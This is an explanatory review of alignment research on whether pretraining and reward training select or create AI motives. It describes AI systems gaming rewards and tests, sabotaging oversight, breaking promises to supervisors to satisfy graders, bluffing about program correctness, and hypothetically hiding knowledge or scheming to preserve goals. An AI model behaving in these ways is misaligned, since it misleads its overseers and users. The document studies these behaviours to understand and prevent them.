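In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model pretrained on a lot of text about dangerous AI systems comes to act like those systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the pretraining text about AI.

### Adding and removing text about AI

For one model, the researchers filtered out any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model". They also filtered out documents in which a word like "robot" appeared together with a word like "kills" or "deceives". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The researchers trained other models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic news articles, research papers and film summaries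 in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each set, when added throughout training, made up about 1% of the training text.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt described it as an AI.

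| Text about AI | Base model, matching questions (%) | Base model, other questions (%) | After post-training, matching questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Bad AI added at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 |
| Good AI added at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

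Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than filtering, and the effect carried over to questions with no matching documents. Part of the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models may come from the test itself. The researchers presented the two options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score 50%, and the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position. Similarly, the rise from 44.7% to 50.8% only reaches the level of guessing. The 73.5% rate is better evidence that text about bad AI can make a model's choices worse.

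Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). It narrowed but did not remove the differences between the models. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AI throughout pretraining chose better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. But late exposure had no such benefit, and they trained each model only once, so the result could be chance.

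The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, and gave the models little direct correction on deception or power-seeking. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell from these models whether the effects would survive the heavier post-training that leading developers use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence on similar methods mixed, citing one study in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear during reasoning training.

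The change in character also seems fairly narrow. Scores on the Big Five personality traits hardly differed between the models. Tice and colleagues tried fiction about kind and loyal AI companions, but it improved the models' choices much less than documents written around the test scenarios did.

### Emergent misalignment without AI villains

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned on all three datasets, including the filtered model and the one whose pretraining included text about good AI throughout. No kind of pretraining consistently protected against this better than the others.

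This result counts against the idea that narrow fine-tuning misaligns models by bringing out the evil AIs of science fiction. The filtered model had seen almost no text about them in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice still misaligned it. But the filter left in text about human villains, such as swindlers, tyrants and bigots. A human source for the misalignment would fit the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. One of the filtered model's misaligned answers demanded strict enforcement of gender roles, a view it could easily have picked up from human writing. The result is therefore compatible with the persona selection model if the assistant draws on human characters as well as fictional AIs. The filter also did not cover the post-training conversations, so the model had some exposure to the subject of AI before it was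 fine-tuned on bad advice.

The good documents' failure to protect the model is less informative than it seems. Suppose they made a malicious character ten times less likely at the start, and such a character is twice as likely as a helpful one to give each piece of bad advice. Four more examples would then cancel the benefit, since 2⁴ = 16 is greater than 10. A full dataset contains far more than four, so all the models could end up misaligned even if their starting odds were very different. Measuring how many bad examples it takes to change each model's behaviour would be a more sensitive test.

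### A character that comments on its reading

Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents describe the AI, whereas Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added comments in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining text. They inserted a short first-person comment at a random point in about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful by a classifier's rating and half harmless. Another model wrote the comments from a "constitution", a list of values that the researchers had drawn up. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text. A special marker preceded each comment and later introduced the assistant's replies in conversation.

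The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Some models were trained on the comments from the start, one only in midtraining, and others never. The researchers then post-trained all of them on the same 300,000 conversations, with replies written in the intended character. The models were too small to discuss hard cases reliably, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options.

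On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model trained on the comments only in midtraining. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, improved even when the comments were added only in midtraining.

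Both projects found that late training can change behaviour, but their results differ on how much starting early adds. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the test scenarios, and training on such text late may teach a model how to answer similar questions without changing its wider priorities. Scale could also matter. When Minder and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, starting early added only about 4 points over midtraining on the same dilemmas. They used one random seed, so the growth from 4 to 19 points needs to be replicated.

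The better choices depended on post-training as well as pretraining. When the researchers replaced the matching post-training replies with the original ones from public datasets, the early start no longer gave its special advantage on the dilemmas. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that post-training has to connect the assistant with the character from pretraining.

To test what carries over from pretraining to post-training, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The model trained with comments from the start still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them. The ordinary model had never been trained on those articles, so the comparison shows that knowledge from pretraining reached the assistant, but not that the articles guided its conduct.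 The dilemmas are better evidence for that. The models with early comments kept their lead on the dilemmas even after further training on chemistry had weakened every model's values.

### How fine-tuning data sets a stance

Developers usually have to work with a finished base model. Bhatia and colleagues studied how post-training affects such a model's values, using 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. As before, a model's value on a topic is the average share of its responses that GPT-4o judged supportive, neutral or opposed.

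Supervised fine-tuning changed these shares early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's responses on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly within the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the neutral share rose by only 1 point, while the supportive share rose by 15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in its dataset, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

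Part of any early change could come from the model learning to answer questions at all, as in the mathematics experiments. But both datasets teach that, and they pushed the same base model towards different stances. Their creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and had no particular view of immigration in mind, so a model can pick up a political stance as a side effect of that training.

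Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported, in a 2026 research update on Gemini, that most of the safety-related properties they examined seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later reinforcement learning. They caution against extending this to other model families. In a follow-up, the team found that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly, so a developer who knows which stage produced a trait may still not be able to remove it by deleting the obvious examples.

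### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the models, then trained them on two popular preference datasets. The models' stances mostly stayed where fine-tuning had put them, which the researchers attribute to a small "value gap" in the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses take much the same position and differ in length, tone or style, so the preference carries little information about values. One exception was climate change, where the share of supportive responses rose by 20 points with PPO, which trains against a separate reward model, and by 27 points with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO.

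They then built a dataset with a wide gap. Another model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and the researchers marked one side as preferred throughout. On immigration, the results for Llama-3-3B depended on the algorithm:

- DPO raised the supportive share by 53 points when support was preferred. When opposition was preferred, it moved the model only part of the way, and opposition did not become the main stance.
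- SimPO raised the supportive share by 15 points when support was preferred.
- PPO changed the supportive share by 2 points or less in either direction. Its penalty for leaving the starting model was strong, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

The odds formula from majority voting explains why the same strength of preference can make a common stance dominant but leave a rare one in the minority. If training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by 7.39, as in the earlier example, a stance that starts at 60% rises to 92%, but one that starts at 5% reaches only 28%. Raising the rarer stance to 50% would take a factor of 19, and raising it to 74% would take a factor of about 55.

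When the value gap is small, the model's earlier stance tends to persist or grow stronger, much as uninformative rewards in the mathematics experiments mostly strengthened what the model already did. A large, consistent gap can change the stance if the penalty is weak enough to allow it.

### From a majority to a default

Real datasets often contain conflicting opinions, with one side in the majority. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, reproduced this with American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly disagree. They trained three base models on mixtures ranging from 0 to 100% of one group's answers and measured

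agreement = n₁/(n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ count the questions on which the model sides with each group. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 0.9, training has amplified the majority. This happened with every combination of methods they tried, on new wordings of questions that the training covered. On questions it did not cover, the stance moved in the same direction but less far. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the amplification.

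Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a preference. They began with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all eleven back to balance. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. With GRPO, some versions could not reach balance on any mixture. GRPO works by comparing a model's own answers, so it has nothing to compare when the model gives the same answer every time, whereas supervised fine-tuning supplies the missing answer directly, as it did for the film quotation.

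### Whether the new stance was chosen or created

Most of these stances are better described as "chosen", because any model trained on a large share of the web can argue for or against immigration. The change also requires little information, since picking one of three stances on each of 11 topics takes at most 11 × log₂3, or about 17 bits.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested directly which stances a model could take before and after training. They used everyday decisions in which each option expresses one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism against collectivism. There were six such differences, and they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They then measured the default, which is the side a model takes when nobody specifies one, and steerability, which is whether it can take either side on request. They also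 measured recognition, or whether it can tell which option belongs to which side. For Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve copies, supervised fine-tuning had these effects on new questions:

| Measure | Before training (%) | After one-sided training (%) | After recognition training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | about 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Takes either side on request | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
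| Recognizes both sides | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The first column supports selection, because the model could already take either side on 88% of the questions. The second shows what Dierking and colleagues call default collapse, and a loss of steerability that extended even to topics absent from training. A developer who wanted only to set a sensible default would also have made the model much worse at serving users who disagree with that default.

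A modest majority can be enough to cause the collapse. After reinforcement learning from simulated human preferences with a very weak penalty, the model gave the trained default on 93% of questions when annotators split 75 to 25, about the same as when they were unanimous. When they split 55 to 45, it gave the default on 70%. The reward model learns which side annotators usually prefer, and training with a weak penalty can turn even a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

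However, the model still retained the opposing view. At one checkpoint, Llama-3.1 gave the requested answer for both sides on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. But when Dierking and colleagues removed the options and asked for a written argument for the opposing side, its answers leaned toward that side, averaging 4.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. Recognition training then restored steerability and mostly kept the new default. This training used labelled examples of both sides, worded much like the steering test, so it may have retaught some of what it seemed to recover. The written answers are better evidence that the opposing view had survived, because they needed no extra training.

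Minder and colleagues conclude from their experiments that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining, but their results support a weaker claim. The ordinary model could surely have defended truthfulness if asked, but the same 300,000 conversations did not lead it to put truthfulness first in unfamiliar dilemmas. A single stance on a familiar subject is easy to select, but an order of priorities that holds up in new situations may need more preparation. They tried only supervised fine-tuning on small models, so longer or different post-training might still have produced that order.

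## Whether reward training can build new motives

Fine-tuning on text mostly selects among positions that a model can already argue. Reinforcement learning might do more, because it rewards the model's own behaviour and developers can run it for a very long time. Marks and colleagues cite a precedent from 2017, when Silver and others trained networks from random weights to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, with no human games to copy. These networks choose moves that help them win much later, so their behaviour is goal-directed. They can't have borrowed it from human characters, because their training included none. If reward training can build a drive to win from random weights, a long enough run might build new drives in a language model.

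### The case for reusing characters

Marks and colleagues expect post-training to adapt a character that the language model learned in pretraining, because this is simpler than building a separate planner. Pretraining has already taught the model to represent people who want things and plan how to get them, and it can apply this ability to almost any goal. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations, in which developers reward behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person might show. Marks and colleagues compare adapting a character to the way evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses in different vertebrates.

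Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe how a reward for correct answers could favour a character that nobody asked for. They treat each answer as written in some style, which a prompt can shift by assigning the model a role, such as a mathematician or a small child. In the ideal result of training,

new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ],

where μ is how often the style leads to a correct answer and β is again the penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose a careful style has a 30% share and is right 80% of the time, while a careless style has a 70% share and is right 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the careful style rises to 53%. A style that starts at zero stays at zero, so in this idealized picture reward training can select a character but never create one.

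The case for reuse is weaker if post-training becomes much longer or its tasks become less like those people do. Marks and colleagues accept that very large amounts of post-training could give a model goals that belong to no character. They also think characters may be a poor fit for some future tasks, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. So far, they have not found that characters became a worse guide to how assistants behave, even though developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025.

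### Where goals could be located

By agency, Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They describe a range of views on what has agency in an AI assistant:

| View | What has goals | What someone who understood only the Assistant would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network simulates | Little or nothing |
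| Router | The characters, and to a limited extent a mechanism that picks between them | The aim behind the choice of character |
| Shoggoth (a tentacled alien creature) | The network itself, which plays the Assistant like a mask | Goals that could override the Assistant's |

The router view allows for a new motive without a new character. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to:

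1. Keep several versions of the Assistant with different personalities and interests.
2. Continually estimate the probability that the user is getting bored.
3. Switch to another version when that probability gets too high.

Suppose the chance that a user leaves is 5% after a character's first message, 10% after its second, 20% after its third and 40% after each later one. A single character would keep the user through six messages 15% of the time, while a router that switches characters after every second message would do so 63% of the time. Training would therefore strengthen the switching, even if none of the characters cared about keeping the user. Each character could truthfully deny having that aim, but engagement would still be the goal that explains the system's behavior.

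Deception could arise in the same way. In Marks and colleagues' example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system conceals what it knows even though neither character has lied.

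Both examples are hypothetical. Marks and colleagues also expect a router to be much simpler than the characters it chooses between. Its aim should therefore be easy to predict from the reward, and the router may not work well in situations unlike those in training.

### What the coin-toss test can show

In the coin-toss test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, completed a user's message so that the coin landed on the side assigned to the task the model preferred. Marks and colleagues tried 50 versions, pairing five tasks the model likes with five it dislikes and swapping which task went with heads. The preference persisted, so a general tendency to write "heads" can't explain it.

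On the shoggoth view, post-training has given the network itself preferences that match the Assistant's. On the operating system view, all the preferences still belong to the Assistant, but its traits have spread to other text the model generates, including the user's side of the conversation. The model may also have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

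In the published example, the disliked task is to help poison a city's water supply, so a trained aversion to harmful text might have the same effect. Marks and colleagues found such an aversion elsewhere when they gave the model the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text. The model always changed the subject.

Outside conversations, post-trained models usually behave much like base models. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the line "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued the text as if the line were part of a data file. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since one might expect a network with its own goals to pursue them in other kinds of text too.

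### Motives that earn equal rewards

If reward training does build a motive, it need not be the one that developers intended. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that a motive gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. For a coding agent, they describe three kinds of motive that could earn the highest possible reward:

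- **Fitness-seeking:** the model wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves.
- **Scheming:** the model has some other long-term goal and seeks reward so that training will leave it in a position to pursue that goal.
- **A patchwork:** the model has many narrow motives, such as passing tests when it writes code and pleasing the reward model when it chats.

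Doing what the developers want may earn less reward than any of these. For example, if some of the tests are wrong, a model that passes them anyway scores higher than one that writes correct code.

A desire for reward and a desire for influence can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. If developers credibly offered high reward for doing something harmful, a model motivated by reward would accept. One motivated by influence would refuse, because the developers would train the tendency away if they saw it accept.

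Mallen and Shlegeris think current models still owe much of their behaviour to pretraining, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would earn more reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* supports this. The researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, but models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for ways to do so.

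Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining to shrink as reward training increases. The variety of training tasks may matter as much as the length of training. In an unfamiliar task, a model with a patchwork of motives may have no suitable habit, even if it can work out what would earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever general aim leads the model to use that knowledge. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a patchwork could be enough to earn reward. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motives.

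### Reward hacking and its spread

A model that learns to cheat on tests can start to misbehave more broadly, as can one trained on insecure code. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and others found that reward hacking in production training developed into broader misalignment. The effects of such training can also depend on the context. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in chat.

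Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a more limited spread. A version of o3-mini that had learned to hack its rewards sabotaged oversight more often than a version that had not. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but its "toxic persona" feature was more active on the test questions than in a model trained without hacking. As in their runs with only a few bad examples, training may have made a malicious character more likely, but not likely enough to appear.

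Researchers disagree about whether reward training amplifies hacking or only preserves what the starting model already did. Under the odds formula for majority voting, all accepted answers grow by the same factor, so wrong answers should keep the same share of the accepted ones. Li, Pandey and Chen tested this with a tiny transformer and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 12.8% of accepted answers.

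When every problem had a different wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5%. When all 64 had the same one, it averaged 16.0%, although the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose in every run, by an average of 60 points. The problems share parameters, so training mostly lowers the probability of a wrong answer that is accepted on one problem and rejected on the other 63, but raises the probability of one that is accepted on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the difference disappeared.

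A model with about 100,000 parameters is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a language model. But the mechanism suggests why a general aim might grow during varied training. Working out what the grader rewards increases reward in nearly all tasks, while a trick that fools one test suite helps in only a few.

### A cheating character or an aim of getting reward

A model that games its tests might be playing a dishonest character, or it might have learned to aim for reward. If it is playing a dishonest character, we would expect it to show other bad traits in unrelated conversations, as in emergent misalignment. If it aims for reward, we would expect it to do whatever it thinks the grader wants, which could include being honest.

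Some of the best evidence comes from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that taught abilities and included no safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how something outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. Metagaming became more common during the run, in tests of both ability and alignment. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

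Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model adopting a misaligned persona, and it gave no misaligned answers to the questions from the original emergent misalignment experiment. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare during this part of training. Even so, in many of the alignment scenarios, the model's misaligned actions became more common or stayed at a similarly high rate.

Reasoning about a grader doesn't show that the grader's wishes decide what the model does. To test this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed about its grader:

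1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents. In these, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

In the documents, the grader and the company want different things, because if the documents described only the grader's wishes, the model might assume that everyone else shared them. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

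| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. But the model kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought the grader valued honesty, which an always dishonest character wouldn't do.

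Højmark and colleagues' tests of coding style make it less likely that the late checkpoint was just better at applying what it learned from documents. The tests set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against each other in pairs. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, though the amount varied between tests. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

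Training a model to hack its rewards had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, reports a much smaller effect in a Kimi K2.5 model that had adopted hacking less strongly.

A model's internal representations also provide evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more exploitable environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

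Reward-seeking is therefore a good candidate for a motive that reward training builds, but these results don't establish that it is new. The early o3 checkpoint already showed some reward-seeking, and the study did not test a base model. Human writing also describes many students who study only for the exam and employees who do whatever pleases the boss. Reward training might have selected an existing character of this kind and taught it what was grading its work.

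Some of the model's language is harder to trace to such a character. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean something outside the scenario that was monitoring or scoring the model. This suggests that training built at least some new concepts around grading, but it doesn't show that training built a new motive.

The results also don't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* explains that this is hard to test because almost any question that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length about what the researchers wanted it to think, and this speculation could support nearly any interpretation.

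### When rewards teach a model to bluff

Training can also make a model dishonest without giving it a general aim of getting reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm, or it could answer "correct", which tests can't prove. Answering "correct" always earned a reward of b, even as a bluff about a buggy program, while the honest answer of "buggy" earned r only if the program failed on the given input.

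If the model's examples work with probability p, honest attempts pay more on average when

p × r/b > 1.

One of their code models found a valid example in 73.5% of its attempts. With r = 1, honesty therefore earns a higher average reward only if the reward for "correct" is below 0.735.

The researchers tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the model could earn a guaranteed reward by answering "I don't know". No run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Just below it, the result depended on whether the model could earn more by improving. The researchers compared the ordinary reward, given by a checker, with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, so both gave the same average reward at the start. On logic puzzles with p × r/b = 0.95, all four models trained with the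 checker became less honest and then recovered, ending at 68 to 85% honesty. All four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing almost every time. The checker rewarded better attempts, so those models could improve until honesty earned more than bluffing.

Raising the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. At three times the break-even level, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On harder logic puzzles, it worked better to improve the model's success rate first and then lower the reward. Three models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, whereas three trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 updates.

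On the easier logic puzzles, the researchers could still read the right answer from the internal activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so training had changed the model's outputs without removing all of its information about the right answer. The bluff was not new, because the starting models could already give either answer. The reward clearly produced the disposition to bluff, but a habit of choosing the safer answer could explain the result, so it is weak evidence of a new motive.

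### Rewards for good conduct

Reward training can spread good behaviour too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model invent difficult conversations to test these traits in 12 fields, such as law and education. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. The resulting model did better than one trained only on the ordinary data on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and scores fell significantly on three.

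In another run, the 5% covered only health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, but its gain on a general test of misalignment was small enough to be chance. The persona selection model would predict these improvements if rewarding careful and honest medical advice selects a careful and honest character.

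But a model that aims for reward might instead learn from the same conversations that graders like honesty and caution. It would then do well on any test where it expected a grader to look for those traits. Højmark and colleagues warn that good scores aren't enough to tell such a model from one that does the right thing for the right reason.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and it stayed better aligned than the comparison model. A change in the model's character explains this more easily than an aim of pleasing graders does, but the researchers say they still need to work out where the resistance comes from.

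## Experiments that could separate selection from creation

When a finished model acquires a trait, researchers usually can't tell whether training selected an existing disposition or created a new one, because they can't vary the model's pretraining and have measured its starting dispositions only roughly. Selection and creation predict different results in the five experiments below.

All five experiments are proposals, and no published study appears to have run any of them in full, although parts of four exist. Shen et al. tried random rewards on safety prompts, but only in two finished chat models. Khattar et al. held majority votes on refusals, but counted final tokens. Minder et al. and Tice et al. trained matched base models, but varied a whole set of values or a whole subject instead of one trait. *Story Imprinting* installed traits at measured doses, but didn't compare how much training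 a familiar value and an invented one would need. No one seems to have published the long comparison of true and random rewards.

### Bounding a trait's starting rate

Every design depends on how often the starting model shows the trait. Suppose researchers read 3,000 ordinary responses and find no instance. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives

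p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore at most about 1 in 1,000, but it may not be zero. A trait with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be missing from 3,000 responses 74% of the time. A training run with 500 updates, 8 prompts per update and 16 answers per prompt produces 64,000 answers. About six of them would show the trait, and any of those could earn a reward. Because no sample can prove that a trait is absent, researchers should also save the answers from training and search them for early instances. They can claim that training created the trait only if it never appears in the starting sample and they find no sign that training amplified a few rare cases.

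The formula assumes independent responses. If one prompt in 50 always brings out the trait and the others never do, the true rate is 2%, or 20 times the bound. Yet a tester who takes 100 responses to each of 30 random prompts would miss the trait 55% of the time. Using 3,000 different prompts avoids the problem.

### Coin-toss rewards across checkpoints

Mao and colleagues' method of training successive checkpoints with random rewards would need few changes to work for values. Researchers would take checkpoints from an open model such as OLMo-3 and from at least two other model families. They would train each checkpoint on prompts where a trait matters, such as requests to assess a weak business plan, and assign rewards by coin toss. They would then measure how often the model flatters on new prompts before and after training, over at least 16 runs per checkpoint. Traits that develop at different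 times, as evil and humour did in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' OLMo-3 experiments, could be compared within one model.

Under selection, a trait that is common at the start should usually take over, and a rare one only occasionally. Under creation, a trait missing from the starting sample would become common in most runs. Only the prompts or the algorithm could cause that, so the design is better at testing whether values behave like habits in mathematics than at finding new values.

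As a control, other runs would use coin tosses on arithmetic prompts to show how far the trait drifts when nothing elicits it. This drift can be considerable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, such as number sequences written by a model that likes a certain animal. Preferences for animals shifted irregularly even when the data came from a model with no such preference. Preferences that started out more probable fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. Measuring in percentages may explain part of this pattern, because doubling the odds moves a trait from 1% to only 2%, but from 40% to 57%. Researchers should therefore compare changes in log-odds as well as percentages.

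Experiments should also match starting rates across model families. In their random-reward runs, Chen and colleagues saw smooth training in models that began near 70% accuracy and much more fluctuation in those that began around 50%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, points out that studies of random rewards have differed in prompts, clipping and models at once. A new study should keep the prompts and clipping fixed when it changes the model.

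### Majority votes on meaning

In this design, the model writes 64 answers to each prompt. A separate judge model, which stays fixed during training, sorts them by meaning into categories such as flattering, frank, mixed and other. Answers in the largest category get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Because the judge sorts by meaning, refusals gain no advantage from ending with the same words.

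In the main control, each prompt gets the same number of rewards, but they are assigned at random among the 64 answers. Any consistent difference between the two runs must come from the vote. In another run, the vote would be on final words, as in Khattar and colleagues' work, to show how much of the earlier result came from wording.

Selection predicts that the leading category on each prompt will approach 100% of answers, whether or not anyone approves of it, and that near-ties will have different winners in different runs. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small Qwen model by majority vote on the 2025 AIME. Hardly any of its majority answers were right, but the share of answers matching the majority rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Creation predicts that a category that led on no prompt will come to lead on most, or that many answers will begin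 to fall under "other".

Shared parameters complicate this prediction, because a category of answer could spread from prompts where it is already the most common to prompts where it isn't. Researchers could measure the spread by training only on prompts where frank answers are the most common and testing on prompts where flattering ones are. If frank answers become the most common there too, training has extended a disposition the model already had.

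### Twin base models

Researchers could pretrain several models from the same initial parameters on the same documents in the same order, varying only how often one trait appears. For example, characters who habitually refuse credit for shared work might appear in no added documents, in 1 of every 100,000 documents, or in 1 of every 1,000. All the models would then receive identical post-training, including about 50 conversations that hint at the trait. The hints are needed because Minder and colleagues' results suggest that the trait might otherwise stay dormant in every model.

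If post-training selects the trait, the trait should be more common in twins whose pretraining data mentioned it more often, and those twins should need fewer hints to show it. If post-training creates the trait, all the twins should end up showing it at about the same rate.

The twins must differ in nothing else, and earlier studies offer several ways to achieve this:

- One extra twin reads the same amount of added text about an unrelated trait.
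- Minder and colleagues kept harmful documents in one model's training batches but did not train it to predict them. The batches stayed identical to those of the ordinary model, although the model learned nothing directly from those documents.
- *Story Imprinting* wrote the dialogue of its preference stories first and added the narration afterwards, so that the narration could vary while the dialogue stayed the same.
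- The characters should match too. In the same study, the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters at elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at other universities.
- The format should also match, since Vetter and colleagues found that villainous documents rarely misaligned a model until they were rewritten as questions and answers.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) shows that researchers can control frequency by inserting artificial tasks into OLMo's pretraining data at set rates. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not, so if a small twin failed to respond to a rare trait, it might have been too small to learn it.

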